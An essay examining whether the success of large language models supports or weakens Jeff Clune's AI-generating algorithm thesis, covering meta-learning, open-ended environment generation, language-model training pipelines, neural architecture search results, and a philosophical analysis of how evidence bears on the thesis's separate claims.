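# Whether the success of large language models vindicates or undercuts the AI-generating algorithm thesis

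## The AI-generating algorithm thesis and how language models are built

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) automatically learns how to produce general AI, with as little as possible designed by hand. The computer scientist Jeff Clune introduced the term in *AI-GAs* (2019) and argued that such an algorithm could reach general AI sooner than the field's usual method, in which people invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then try to combine them. He used "general AI" to mean, roughly, AI at least as smart as humans, and declined to define it more precisely.

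Since then, the most capable AI systems have been large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. People design most of the machinery of these systems and wrote most of the text they first learn from, so the method Clune expected to lose appears to be winning. It is less clear whether this counts against him, because he hedged the thesis in several places and because language models learn much that earlier researchers tried to build by hand. Clune has not given up the idea. In an undated essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he treats AI-GAs as another name for self-improving AI and mentions that he recently co-founded a company to build it, Recursive Superintelligence. The company's launch announcement, as quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from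 stealth with $650 million*, is much bolder than his 2019 paper, calling recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence".

### The manual path

Clune calls the usual method the manual path and divides it into two phases. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence. He says most machine-learning papers either add a block or improve one, for example by introducing a new kind of memory, a better way to explore, or a better optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the network). He listed nearly sixty candidate blocks and called the list very partial. It includes attention, layer normalization and the optimizer Adam, all of which have since become standard parts of language models.

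Phase Two, which he thought people rarely discuss, is the work of putting the blocks together. He expected it to be difficult for several reasons. The number of possible combinations is huge. Blocks also interact, so a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. And a machine made of dozens or hundreds of black boxes would be very hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations he could point to in 2019 had around six to thirteen blocks. He also thought the work was a poor fit for scientific culture, because universities and laboratories reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, while Phase Two might need something like the Apollo program.

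### The arguments from history and from evolution

Clune argues first from the history of the field that an algorithm could do all this instead, and computer vision is his clearest case. Researchers began by trying to program sight directly, and failed. Next they wrote feature detectors by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, which are fixed formulas that turn patches of an image into descriptions of local edges and gradients. A learning algorithm then learned only how to use those features to recognise, say, a pedestrian. Around 2012 there was enough data and computing power to learn the whole system from pixels. The learned systems performed better, and the same approach worked for many other visual tasks. Clune saw the same pattern in speech, touch and translation, and expected it to extend to machine learning's own architectures, settings and learning algorithms.

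The vision example supports the last step less firmly than the earlier ones. In 2012, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, but people still designed the convolutional network and its training procedure. Predicting a system that learns its own learning algorithm means extrapolating the trend up a level, and in 2019 the evidence at that level was recent. Clune could cite architecture search, in which an algorithm looks for good network designs, and early work on learned learning rules. Architecture search had already produced designs that beat human ones on some image benchmarks.

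Clune's other argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a simple and, in his words, "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", and given the right conditions it went from the first replicators to the human mind. No one has a comparable proof for the manual path. But evolution had a planet and billions of years to run on, and Clune says outright that it used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He is betting that researchers can identify what made evolution productive and reproduce it with much less computation, which evolution's success does not prove is possible.

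### The three pillars and the two loops

An AI-GA would have to learn three things that people now mostly design: the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments or data it trains on. Clune calls these the three pillars. He wrote that nobody had yet tried to combine them.

Learning the architecture and learning the learning algorithm are both forms of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Meta-learning has two loops. Let $m$ stand for the settings of a learner, which might include its architecture, its starting weights or its learning rule. The inner loop takes a learner with settings $m$, trains it on one task $\tau$, and ends with trained weights $w(m,\tau)$. The outer loop then changes $m$ so as to reduce the average error that remains after training:

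$$J(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L_\tau(w(m,\tau))\big]$$

Here $L_\tau$ is the error on task $\tau$, and the average is over the tasks. The outer loop scores the learner on its performance after training, not before.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the learner is a single number $w$, each task is a target number $c$, and the error is $(w-c)^2$. The inner loop begins at a starting value $s$ and takes one step of gradient descent (a move in the direction that reduces the error) with step size $a$, which gives

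$$w = s - 2a(s-c).$$

In this example, $a$ is 0.25, so one step covers half the distance to the target, and the two tasks have targets 2 and 6. Starting from $s=0$, the learner reaches 1 on the first task and 3 on the second, giving errors of 1 and 9 and an average of 5. The outer loop then computes how that average changes with $s$. The slope is $(s-4)/2$, which is $-2$ at the start, so an outer step of size 1 moves $s$ to 2. Training from there leaves errors of 0 and 4, an average of 2. Another outer step moves $s$ to 3 and lowers the average to 1.25. The process settles at $s=4$, midway between the targets, with an average error of 1.

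Changing the start alone cannot reduce the error any further. If the outer loop can also change the step size $a$, it will find that 0.5 lands exactly on the target from any start. This also works for a target of 9, which was not among the outer loop's tasks, whereas the learner with a start of 4 and the old step size reaches only 6.5. A good start stores knowledge about the tasks used in the outer loop, while a good learning rule can carry over to new ones. It does so here because the error has the same shape in every task.

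Real methods differ in what they include in $m$. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, learns starting weights and keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop, much like the first half of the example. In another family of methods, the learner is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. The outer loop sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed during a task. The network stores what it learns about the task in its changing activations, so the outer loop produces the learning algorithm itself. Clune found this version appealing because it resembles the relation between evolution and brains, and because it might yield a better learning algorithm than any people have written.

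In the toy example, someone still had to pick the targets 2 and 6. Meta-learning shifts the designer's work from algorithms to tasks, and the environments pillar is meant to automate that work too. Clune considered this pillar the hardest and least studied of the three. He argues that simply rewarding environments for producing intelligence would not work, because for most of the search the reward would give no signal or a misleading one. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work he builds on: breeding the bacteria that did best on IQ tests would not produce humans. He prefers open-ended search, which keeps producing new and interesting results without a fixed final goal.

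His own group's first attempt was the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). It starts with a simulated walking robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, the algorithm copies the course and alters it slightly, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller stump, and tests the current robots on the new version. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all of them nor too easy for any. The robot that does best on the new course then trains there, while the old pairs of robot and course continue in parallel. Sometimes a robot that had learned its skills on one course replaced a robot that was stuck on another. Clune acknowledged that a generator of obstacle courses will never produce a door or a game of chess, let alone a problem in mathematics. For a more general generator, he suggested rewarding the creation of environments that agents learn faster because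 of what they learned elsewhere, and in which they still have something to learn. He doubted that any of his suggestions would work without changes.

### How confident Clune was, and what he allowed

The paper's abstract calls the two paths "roughly equally promising". In the section on which will produce general AI first, Clune says that on balance he thinks the AI-GA path is more likely to, but that he is highly uncertain and either could get there first. He gives no probability. In the conclusion he says that his main aim was not to show that either path is better or faster, and that even a 1 to 5 percent chance of AI-GAs coming first would justify a matching share of research. He also thought them worth pursuing even if they came second, because they might reveal something about how intelligence arises.

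Much of his doubt concerned computing power. AI-GAs need far more of it than the manual path does, and he granted that this gives the manual path an advantage while computing power is scarce. He wrote that his confidence would have risen greatly if vastly more had appeared overnight. He also expected the manual path to produce the better and more useful systems "in the near to middle term", as HOG and SIFT did before 2012. So he predicted that hand-built systems would do well, as they have since 2019. But he put no date on the middle term, which makes his forecast that AI-GAs would eventually overtake the manual path hard to prove wrong.

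He did allow for human data. He suggested that an environment generator might have access to the internet and learn to make tasks from it, such as classifying real images, imitating people in online videos, solving textbook problems, and working through existing benchmarks, some of them in language. Such tasks might speed up the search and make the resulting AI better at communicating with people. This comes close to what language models do, except that their first stage of training uses a single task chosen by people, predicting the next piece of text, rather than a changing series of tasks that a learned generator makes from human material.

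The thesis also allows borrowing from the manual path. An AI-GA "does not start from scratch", Clune writes, and might begin with neural networks, particular kinds of artificial neuron and populations of agents that people have specified. He expects each path to contribute to the other, and expects hybrids that would be hard to assign to either. He also considers whether the manual path might need only a few building blocks instead of hundreds. If so, he says, a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA, and "true unification would validate it". This is the most flexible passage in the paper. On a generous reading, the thesis deserves a good share of the credit for any success that rests on a simple enough recipe, whoever wrote it.

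### How developers make a language model

The companies with the strongest models do not publish full details of how they build them, so the best information comes from teams that do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It describes a family of models built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, and the team also released the models' data, code and intermediate versions.

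The designers first fix the architecture. Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, a network whose central operation, attention, lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions according to their computed relevance. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes both sizes of the model, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, as dense transformers, meaning that every weight is used in every prediction. Other teams combine designs, as in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), whose models use both transformer layers and Mamba layers, which keep a compact running state instead of looking back over the whole text. These models also split part of the network into "experts", only a few of which process any one token.

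Then comes pretraining. The weights start out random, and the network reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A network that gave the true next token a probability of one half scores about $-0.7$ for that token. One that gave it one in a hundred scores about $-4.6$. Nothing in the formula mentions grammar or facts, but a network that has picked them up predicts better.

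For Olmo 3, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic papers. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, chose the proportions of the sources and repeated the documents they judged best. They then trained the model on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called "midtraining", and finally on long documents so that it could handle long inputs. Other teams follow much the same order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, midtraining on about 100 billion and then an extension to longer texts.

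A pretrained network continues text, which differs from answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good responses, using the same objective as before but counting only the response tokens. The data at this stage are no longer purely human. The Olmo team's examples include synthetic ones with long written reasoning, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the team used about 4.9 million hours of processor time to generate data for the later stages. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

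The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes attempts at a problem, a checker scores them (for example, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the code), and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Writing the attempts takes most of the time and energy. The Olmo team removed prompts that the model already solved too often, since it had little left to learn from them. POET also rejects obstacle courses that are too easy, as well as those that are too hard, but the Olmo filter selects from problems that people assembled.

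Training the flagship Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two stages after it. During the other nine, the team ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings and compared the results, so the researchers were running much of the outer loop themselves.

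The order of the stages is a convention that isn't settled. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained networks. This worked very early in pretraining and often matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it substantially redesigned the later stages after its previous model, adding a step in which the new model learns from several teacher models at once.

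### The apparent conflict

By the standard of the three pillars, this recipe looks like the manual path. People choose the architecture, write the objectives and the optimizer, and decide the order of the training stages. No algorithm invents an ever-growing series of environments, and most of the training data is text that people had already written, which the developers filter and mix. Clune had called AI-GAs "a bet on learning in simulated worlds", and he named transformers among the things that manual researchers build. When discussing safety, he grouped generating text with playing Go as kinds of training that would never suddenly produce a sentient machine, whatever the computing power. Sentience differs from general intelligence, but the remark does suggest that in 2019 he did not see text prediction as the route to an AI-GA.

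Even the problems of Phase Two have appeared roughly as Clune described them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on a test of very long inputs fell after extra training on software engineering, so NVIDIA's team added a short recovery stage of about 9 billion tokens. This was an ordinary engineering fix, and the Olmo 3 paper, which has 67 authors, describes a project much smaller than an Apollo program. If general AI arrives by this route, the manual path will have produced it first, though Clune thought it more likely that it wouldn't, and with much less difficulty than he foresaw.

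A defender of the thesis can reply that one kind of network, one main objective and a great deal of data replaced decades of hand-written grammars and language features, much as learned features had replaced HOG and SIFT in computer vision. This is close to the "unification" that Clune said would prove him right. Which description fits depends on whether one looks at what the network learned or at the system used to train it. The ambiguity was already present in Clune's citations. He cites BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, as an example of attention, one of the hand-made building blocks of the manual path. About a page later, he cites it again as evidence that learned systems were replacing hand-designed ones.

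## Four claims inside the thesis and what would count for or against each

Clune could cite BERT on both sides because his thesis combines four claims, and a language model can support one while counting against another. The trend claim is that learned parts eventually replace the hand-designed parts of AI systems. The feasibility claim is that an AI-GA can produce general AI with an attainable amount of computing power. The speed claim is that AI-GAs will produce general AI before the manual path does. The value claim is that AI-GAs are worth pursuing even if they are slower.

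The speed claim can be true only if the feasibility claim is, since a method that never reaches general AI can't reach it first. Otherwise, one claim could fairly easily be true while another is false. Engineers might replace the optimizer, then the architecture, then the choice of data with learned versions over several decades, and still assemble the system themselves. The trend claim would then be true although no single algorithm had produced general AI. An AI-GA might also produce general AI, but twenty years after a hand-built system did. Clune says the research will be valuable "even if creating an AI-GA ultimately proves impossible", so he thinks the value claim could be true even if the feasibility and speed claims are both false.

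### How firmly Clune holds each claim

Clune states the trend claim as a belief, with little hedging. He is most specific about architectures, where he thinks it reasonable to assume that automated search will replace human design "in the years and decades to come". He responds to the objection about cost by pointing out that training deep networks was also expensive in 2010.

Clune is more careful about feasibility. He writes that the three pillars "should produce general AI" if researchers can get them to work well. He predicts that this approach will need orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, but he leaves open whether enough computing power will exist before the manual path succeeds.

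The speed claim is his best guess, and it rests partly on another guess, that an AI-GA needs fewer building blocks than a hand-built mind. He adds that small teams can start on AI-GAs now, whereas the manual path has to wait for a project on the scale of the Apollo program, and that AI-GAs can use however much computing power is available. This last point follows Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher who argued that simple methods that can use massive computation tend to work best in the long run.

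He asserts the value claim most strongly. Whichever path wins, he sees "little uncertainty that we are underinvesting" in AI-GAs. One attraction is that separate runs might produce quite different kinds of mind to compare. But his case for more money assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks, and he thinks AI-GA research is more dangerous than the manual path.

His company, Recursive, now describes the trend more broadly than the 2019 version did, saying on its website that "hand-designed methods are replaced by AI-driven processes". If a language model writes a new optimizer as ordinary code, an AI-driven process has produced it, but it is debatable whether the optimizer was *learned* in the outer-loop sense.

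### What would move each claim

The trend claim would gain support if a leading developer replaced a hand-designed optimizer or architecture with a learned one because it did better, and competitors followed. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI systems had not yet produced a paradigm shift like the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If one did, that would be strong evidence for at least the company's version of the claim. The best evidence against the trend would be developers adopting a learned component, having plenty of computing power to improve it, and still going back to a hand-written one because it works better. A delay alone would be weak evidence against the claim, which is about what happens "eventually" and has no deadline.

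Evidence for feasibility would be a small system that combines all three pillars and keeps acquiring new kinds of skill as its compute increases. If it levelled off, that would count against the claim. Clune describes a similar limit in earlier work. Programs that learned by playing against themselves got very good at Go and the video game Dota, but no amount of self-play at Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry. He attributes this to the fixed environment. If systems that also generate their environments stall in the same way, a fixed environment can't be the reason.

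The arrival of general AI would settle the speed claim. Before then, the claim would become more likely if an AI-GA overtook the best hand-built systems across a wide range of work, and it becomes less likely as hand-built systems improve while no AI-GA comes close to them. Clune counts it as an advantage of open-ended search that nobody has to define or measure general AI, because "we will know it when we see it". That may be enough for running a search, but judging which approach produced general AI first requires a clearer definition, since two people could look at the same model and disagree about whether it qualified.

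The value claim depends on how the benefits compare with the risks and with other uses of the money, so evidence matters to it only by bearing on one of these. Useful by-products count in its favor. Clune lists several from related search methods, including a robot that adapts to serious damage in a minute or two, and Clune's recent essay points to automated methods that find failures in current models. A serious accident with an open-ended system would count against the value claim but not the others, and a runaway AI-GA might even confirm the feasibility claim.

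### Evidence against a claim and evidence against a reason

Most of the evidence from language models is less direct than this. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat an argument. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he imagines someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some swans aren't white. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom the person trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which removes a reason for believing that some swans aren't white without giving any reason to think that they all are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* adds a third kind, undermining, which contradicts one of an argument's premises.

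If a mainly hand-designed language model reached general AI with no AI-GA ahead of it, that would rebut the speed claim. Strong models short of that rebut it weakly at most, because Clune expected hand-built systems to lead for a while. They weaken his reasons for the claim more than the claim itself. One reason was that AI-GAs could use huge amounts of computing power. Sutton's observation about computing power may well be right, but language models undercut the argument Clune drew from it, because next-token prediction also uses huge amounts and the observation therefore no longer favours AI-GAs over the manual path. Language models also undermine his premise that Phase Two would need an Apollo program, since Olmo 3 was built without one, though the leading companies spend vastly more and may be closer to one.

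Philosophers dispute how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that it requires a further belief about what the original belief is based on, but Casullo (2018) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. In practice, it clearly matters why someone holds the speed claim. If someone expects AI-GAs to get there first because evolution produced the human mind, their reason is not weakened when Phase Two turns out to be manageable.

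The argument from evolution also has a weakness unrelated to language models. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion. Earth's history therefore shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but not that it usually does. An AI-GA that copied evolution's principles might need many planets' worth of attempts.

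*Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching the computation behind the evolution of intelligence on even one planet would take more than a century of Moore's Law. At one doubling every two years, a century gives fifty doublings, a factor of about $10^{15}$, so the savings Clune predicts would have to be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom go on to look for ways to salvage the evolutionary argument. Clune doesn't assume that intelligence arises easily, and he lists how likely it is to emerge among the questions that AI-GAs might one day answer.

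### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how the same evidence can move one claim a long way and leave another where it was. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that someone in 2019 gave the speed claim a probability of 0.4. Let $S$ be the success of language models since then, and suppose that $S$ had a probability of 0.2 if the speed claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Then

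$$P(\text{speed}\mid S) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.44} \approx 0.18.$$

The claim loses more than half its probability because $S$ was three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A defender would dispute the 0.2 probability of $S$ if the claim is true. Clune expected hand-built systems to do well first, so perhaps $S$ was nearly as likely on his view as on the opposite one. Replacing 0.2 with 0.5 gives the claim a probability of about 0.36, which means the evidence from language models barely changes it.

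If the trend claim starts at a probability of 0.7, and $S$ had a probability of 0.44 whether or not the claim is true, then observing $S$ leaves the claim at 0.7. Someone who thinks that learned parts should have replaced more of the training machinery by now would consider $S$ less likely if the trend claim is true than if it is false, so their probability for the trend claim would fall too.

In this example, evidence against the speed claim also somewhat lowers the probability of the feasibility claim, because AI-GAs can come first only if they work. Suppose the observer gives 0.4 to AI-GAs working and coming first, 0.3 to their working but coming second, and 0.3 to their not working at all. If $S$ has a probability of 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the other two, observing it lowers feasibility from 0.7 to $(0.08+0.18)/0.44$, or about 0.59. Nobody has learned anything about how hard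 AI-GAs are to build; the observer has only become less confident that they will come first.

Suppose the observer thinks $S$ was more likely if the speed claim is false, because $S$ shows that Phase Two is manageable. If the observer also lowers the starting 0.4 because Phase Two turned out to be manageable, they count the same evidence twice.

### Two hard cases

Suppose people design a system by hand that reaches general AI and then designs its own successors. The manual path would have reached general AI first, so the speed claim would be false, but the successors may well support the trend claim. Clune came close to discussing this case in 2019, when he wrote that general AI from either path could speed up research on the other.

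The newer statements make the verdict less clear because they are about superintelligence, and self-improvement might still be the fastest way to get there from general AI. The company's announcement could therefore come true even if the 2019 claim about the fastest path to general AI had failed. Its bearing on the thesis would also depend on whether AI systems that do AI research count as AI-GAs.

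Clune has at least put dates on self-improving AI. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that he gives it about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. A single 50 percent forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a sceptic had said 10 percent for the same five years, the arrival of self-improving AI by July 2031 would favour Clune's forecast by five to one, but its absence would favour the sceptic's by only 1.8 to one.

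The two would also have to agree on what counts as arrival. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) describes the company's bet as AI that improves itself "without human intervention". In Schlak's article, the computer scientist Zitong Yang sets a similar standard, saying that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's models should improve.

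The other hard case is an algorithm that starts from a model pretrained on human text, then generates its own tasks and learns from them until it reaches general AI. Early in his 2019 paper, Clune describes an AI-GA as an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch", but he later says that it does not start from scratch. In a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he expected pretraining to be one of the essential ingredients.

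This case would certainly support the feasibility of AI-GAs that start from human data, and those who regard pretraining as a shortcut would call it a plain win for the thesis. Whether it supports the speed claim depends on where the ability came from, which an experiment could help to find out. Researchers could give the same pretrained model the same computing budget but let people choose the tasks. If it did about as well, the task generator would have added little, and most of the credit would belong to a pretraining method that people designed. If it fell far behind, the generator would have done something the human designers couldn't. Neither result would show that an AI-GA can manage without human data, as evolution did.

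### Whether anything could refute the thesis

A defender could count both hard cases as support for the thesis, along with any success that rests on a few simple principles, since Clune said that unification would validate his approach. Almost the only result left to favour the manual path would be a machine made of hundreds of hand-built parts that never goes on to improve itself. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if one can specify observations that would prove it wrong, and this version of the thesis barely meets that standard. If language models were just as likely to succeed whether the thesis is true or false, their success is not evidence either way, so anyone who defends the thesis like this can't also claim that language models vindicate it.

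The charge of unfalsifiability is unfair to the 2019 paper as a whole, because general AI from a hand-built system would refute its speed claim, whatever that system did afterward. The charge fits the trend claim better, because that claim sets no date.

A thesis can reasonably be adjusted after a setback. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, thought that scientists were right to protect a core of central ideas by changing the assumptions around it. For nearly three centuries, astronomers maintained that the Earth moves although nobody could detect the slight shift in the nearest stars that this implied. Better telescopes revealed the shift in 1838. But Lakatos also required a research programme to keep making surprising predictions, some of which turn out to be true. Newton's mechanics, for example, let Halley predict when and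 where a comet would return. In Lakatos's view, Marxists explained their failed predictions only after the event.

By this standard, the new role for pretraining is a doubtful adjustment. Clune had already suggested in 2019 that human data might speed things up, but treating pretraining as likely essential, rather than as a possible aid, mostly brings the thesis into line with what had already worked. To earn credit, the revised thesis needs a prediction that a supporter of the manual path would reject. One candidate is that by 2031, of two systems with the same pretrained model and computing budget, the one that generates its own training tasks will clearly outperform the one whose tasks people choose.

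## Hand-designed parts of language models as evidence against the thesis

The simplest argument that language models undercut Clune's thesis is that he expected learned designs to replace hand-made ones, but people designed the parts that made these models work. On this argument, the field's biggest success came from the method he expected to be replaced, which weakens his thesis.

Clune expected learned designs to win, but over decades. He also granted that when time is short, the fastest way to a decent system usually involves a lot of built-in human knowledge. Adam dates from 2014 and the transformer from 2017, so he already knew in 2019 that people had designed the main parts. The new evidence is that no learned design has replaced them since. Clune recommended AI-GA research as a way to "future-proof" one's work, and asked whether anyone who could go back fifteen years would devote a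 career to the hand-designed vision features HOG and SIFT. But a researcher who ignored that advice in 2019 and kept refining transformers by hand would have done very well over the next seven years.

### Which parts people designed

The claim that people designed the parts needs checking part by part. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe, a transformer with four refinements, that the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of open models share. Rotary position encoding marks each token's place by rotating its vectors. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several attention heads share some of their data. RMS normalization keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size. SwiGLU is an activation function, one of the simple nonlinear formulas applied between a network's matrix multiplications. The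 usual optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

In the table, "designed" means that a person wrote the part down, "tuned by search" means that people or programs tried many versions and kept the best, and "learned" means that an algorithm fitted the part to data.

| Part | Usual choice | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, sometimes mixed with other kinds of layer | Designed; sizes often tuned by search |
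| Activation function | SwiGLU | One ingredient found by search; the rest designed |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Designed; learning rate and other settings tuned by search |
| Pretraining objective | Predict the next token | Designed |
| Tokenizer | Byte-pair encoding | Procedure designed; vocabulary learned |
| Data selection | Filters, removal of duplicates, a mix of sources | Rules designed; some filters learned; proportions sometimes tuned by search |
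| Reward | Answer checkers and human or model preferences | Checkers designed; models of preference learned |

The argument is right about the objective and nearly right about the architecture and the optimizer, but it is weaker for the items further down the table. For example, byte-pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, so in English "t" and "h" soon become "th", and then "the". Nobody writes the vocabulary by hand, but the procedure only counts pairs, without testing whether the resulting vocabulary improves the model, so it has no outer loop in the sense that matters to Clune.

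Data selection comes closer to what Clune proposed. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on text from NVIDIA's CLIMB project, which sorts documents into clusters and uses small trial models to adjust the clusters' proportions over several rounds. This is an outer loop around training that changes the training data, which belong to Clune's environments pillar. But it only chooses among existing texts, whereas Clune wanted an algorithm that makes new tasks.

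A table like this also leaves out whatever the trained network does for itself, including any learning algorithm that arises inside it.

### Searching for architectures

People have tried hard to automate the top row of the table. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters. A program builds the network, trains it and measures its accuracy on held-back images. The cube of that accuracy is the reward $R$, and the controller's weights then move in the direction

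$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log P(a_{t,k}\mid a_{1,k},\dots,a_{t-1,k})\,(R_k-b),$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is choice number $t$ for network $k$, $n$ is the number of networks in the batch and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to above-average networks become more likely, and the others less likely. Cubing stretches the differences near the top. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 are 0.05 apart, but their cubes are about 0.13 apart.

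The controller trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best design had an error rate of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 3.74 percent for the best earlier network of a similar kind. A newer hand-designed network listed in the paper did better, at 3.46 percent. People also contributed a good deal to the searched design. They restricted it to convolutional layers, offered four options for each of the three choices, and decided when the networks should get deeper. These limits still left 64 combinations per layer, or about $10^{27}$ for a network of fifteen layers, before counting the connections between them.

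Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that carries a language model's state from word to word. The cell they found reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard language test, 3.6 lower than the previous best. (A perplexity of 62 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 62 words.) The next year, researchers published the transformer, which has no recurrent cell. The search had improved a component that the field was about to drop, and it couldn't have produced the transformer, because the operations it could combine weren't able to express one.

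### Starting from the transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better design than the transformer. The algorithm kept a population of 100 designs and scored each by how well it learned to translate English into German. At each step it drew a sample of 30, copied the best with a few random changes, and trained the copy. The copy then replaced the worst design in another sample of 30.

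Fully training one design took about ten hours on one of Google's TPU chips, and the team could not find a task that needed less computing and still predicted the result well enough. So they trained each new design briefly and gave more training only to those that cleared a hurdle set by an earlier average. Of 15,000 designs in the main search, more than 13,000 stopped at the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion, which still equals about 3,260 full training runs.

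In a set of smaller trials, the search benefited most from starting with the transformer, which people had designed. Searches that began with copies of the transformer reached an average perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the transformer itself. Searches that began with random designs reached only 5.23, worse than the human design they were meant to beat. The way the search divided its budget mattered much less. Without hurdles, giving each candidate anywhere from 15,000 to 300,000 steps produced averages between 4.53 and 4.61.

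The Evolved Transformer's lead also shrank as the models grew. It was 0.7 points at about 7 million weights but only 0.2 at more than 200 million on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave evolution much more freedom. Its candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, though a program could build it from them. This made the space far harder to search. When the team generated random programs as long as the transformer's, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search again had to begin with copies of the transformer.

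After about 25,000 candidates, the search produced a design called Primer. Most of its advantage comes from two changes. One squares the output of the usual activation function, ReLU, so that $\max(0,x)$ becomes $\max(0,x)^2$. The other adds a small convolution inside attention that mixes each position with the two before it. The evolved program also contained useless or harmful parts, such as a step that multiplied a signal by $-1.12$ to no effect and a way of sharing weights that generally hurt performance. People ran the experiments that separated the useful changes from the rest, then recommended an ordinary transformer with just those two changes.

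Primer's advantage depends on what it is compared with. A plain model called T5 took 15,700 TPU hours to reach a certain quality, while Primer took 3,800, less than a quarter as many. But a transformer with a few improvements that people had already chosen took 4,600, so most of the reduction was possible without Primer. At a more demanding target the gap was wider, with Primer taking 8,300 hours and the improved transformer 16,500. With 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a transformer modelled on a small version of GPT-3 while using a third of the training compute. Even these models were orders of magnitude smaller than the best of the time, as So and colleagues noted.

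### Independent tests

People who did not invent a design are better placed to test it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. Most made no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer finished pretraining with a loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the plain transformer's 1.838, and it ran more slowly. It did better on a set of language-understanding tests, but on English-to-German translation, the task that had guided its evolution, it scored 26.58 against the plain transformer's 26.62.

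The fixed settings may have put the Evolved Transformer at a disadvantage. Its original paper reported that it did best with a particular schedule for lowering the learning rate, but Narang and colleagues used another. They argued that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on such details. They also tried to improve the results of a different design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the plain transformer.

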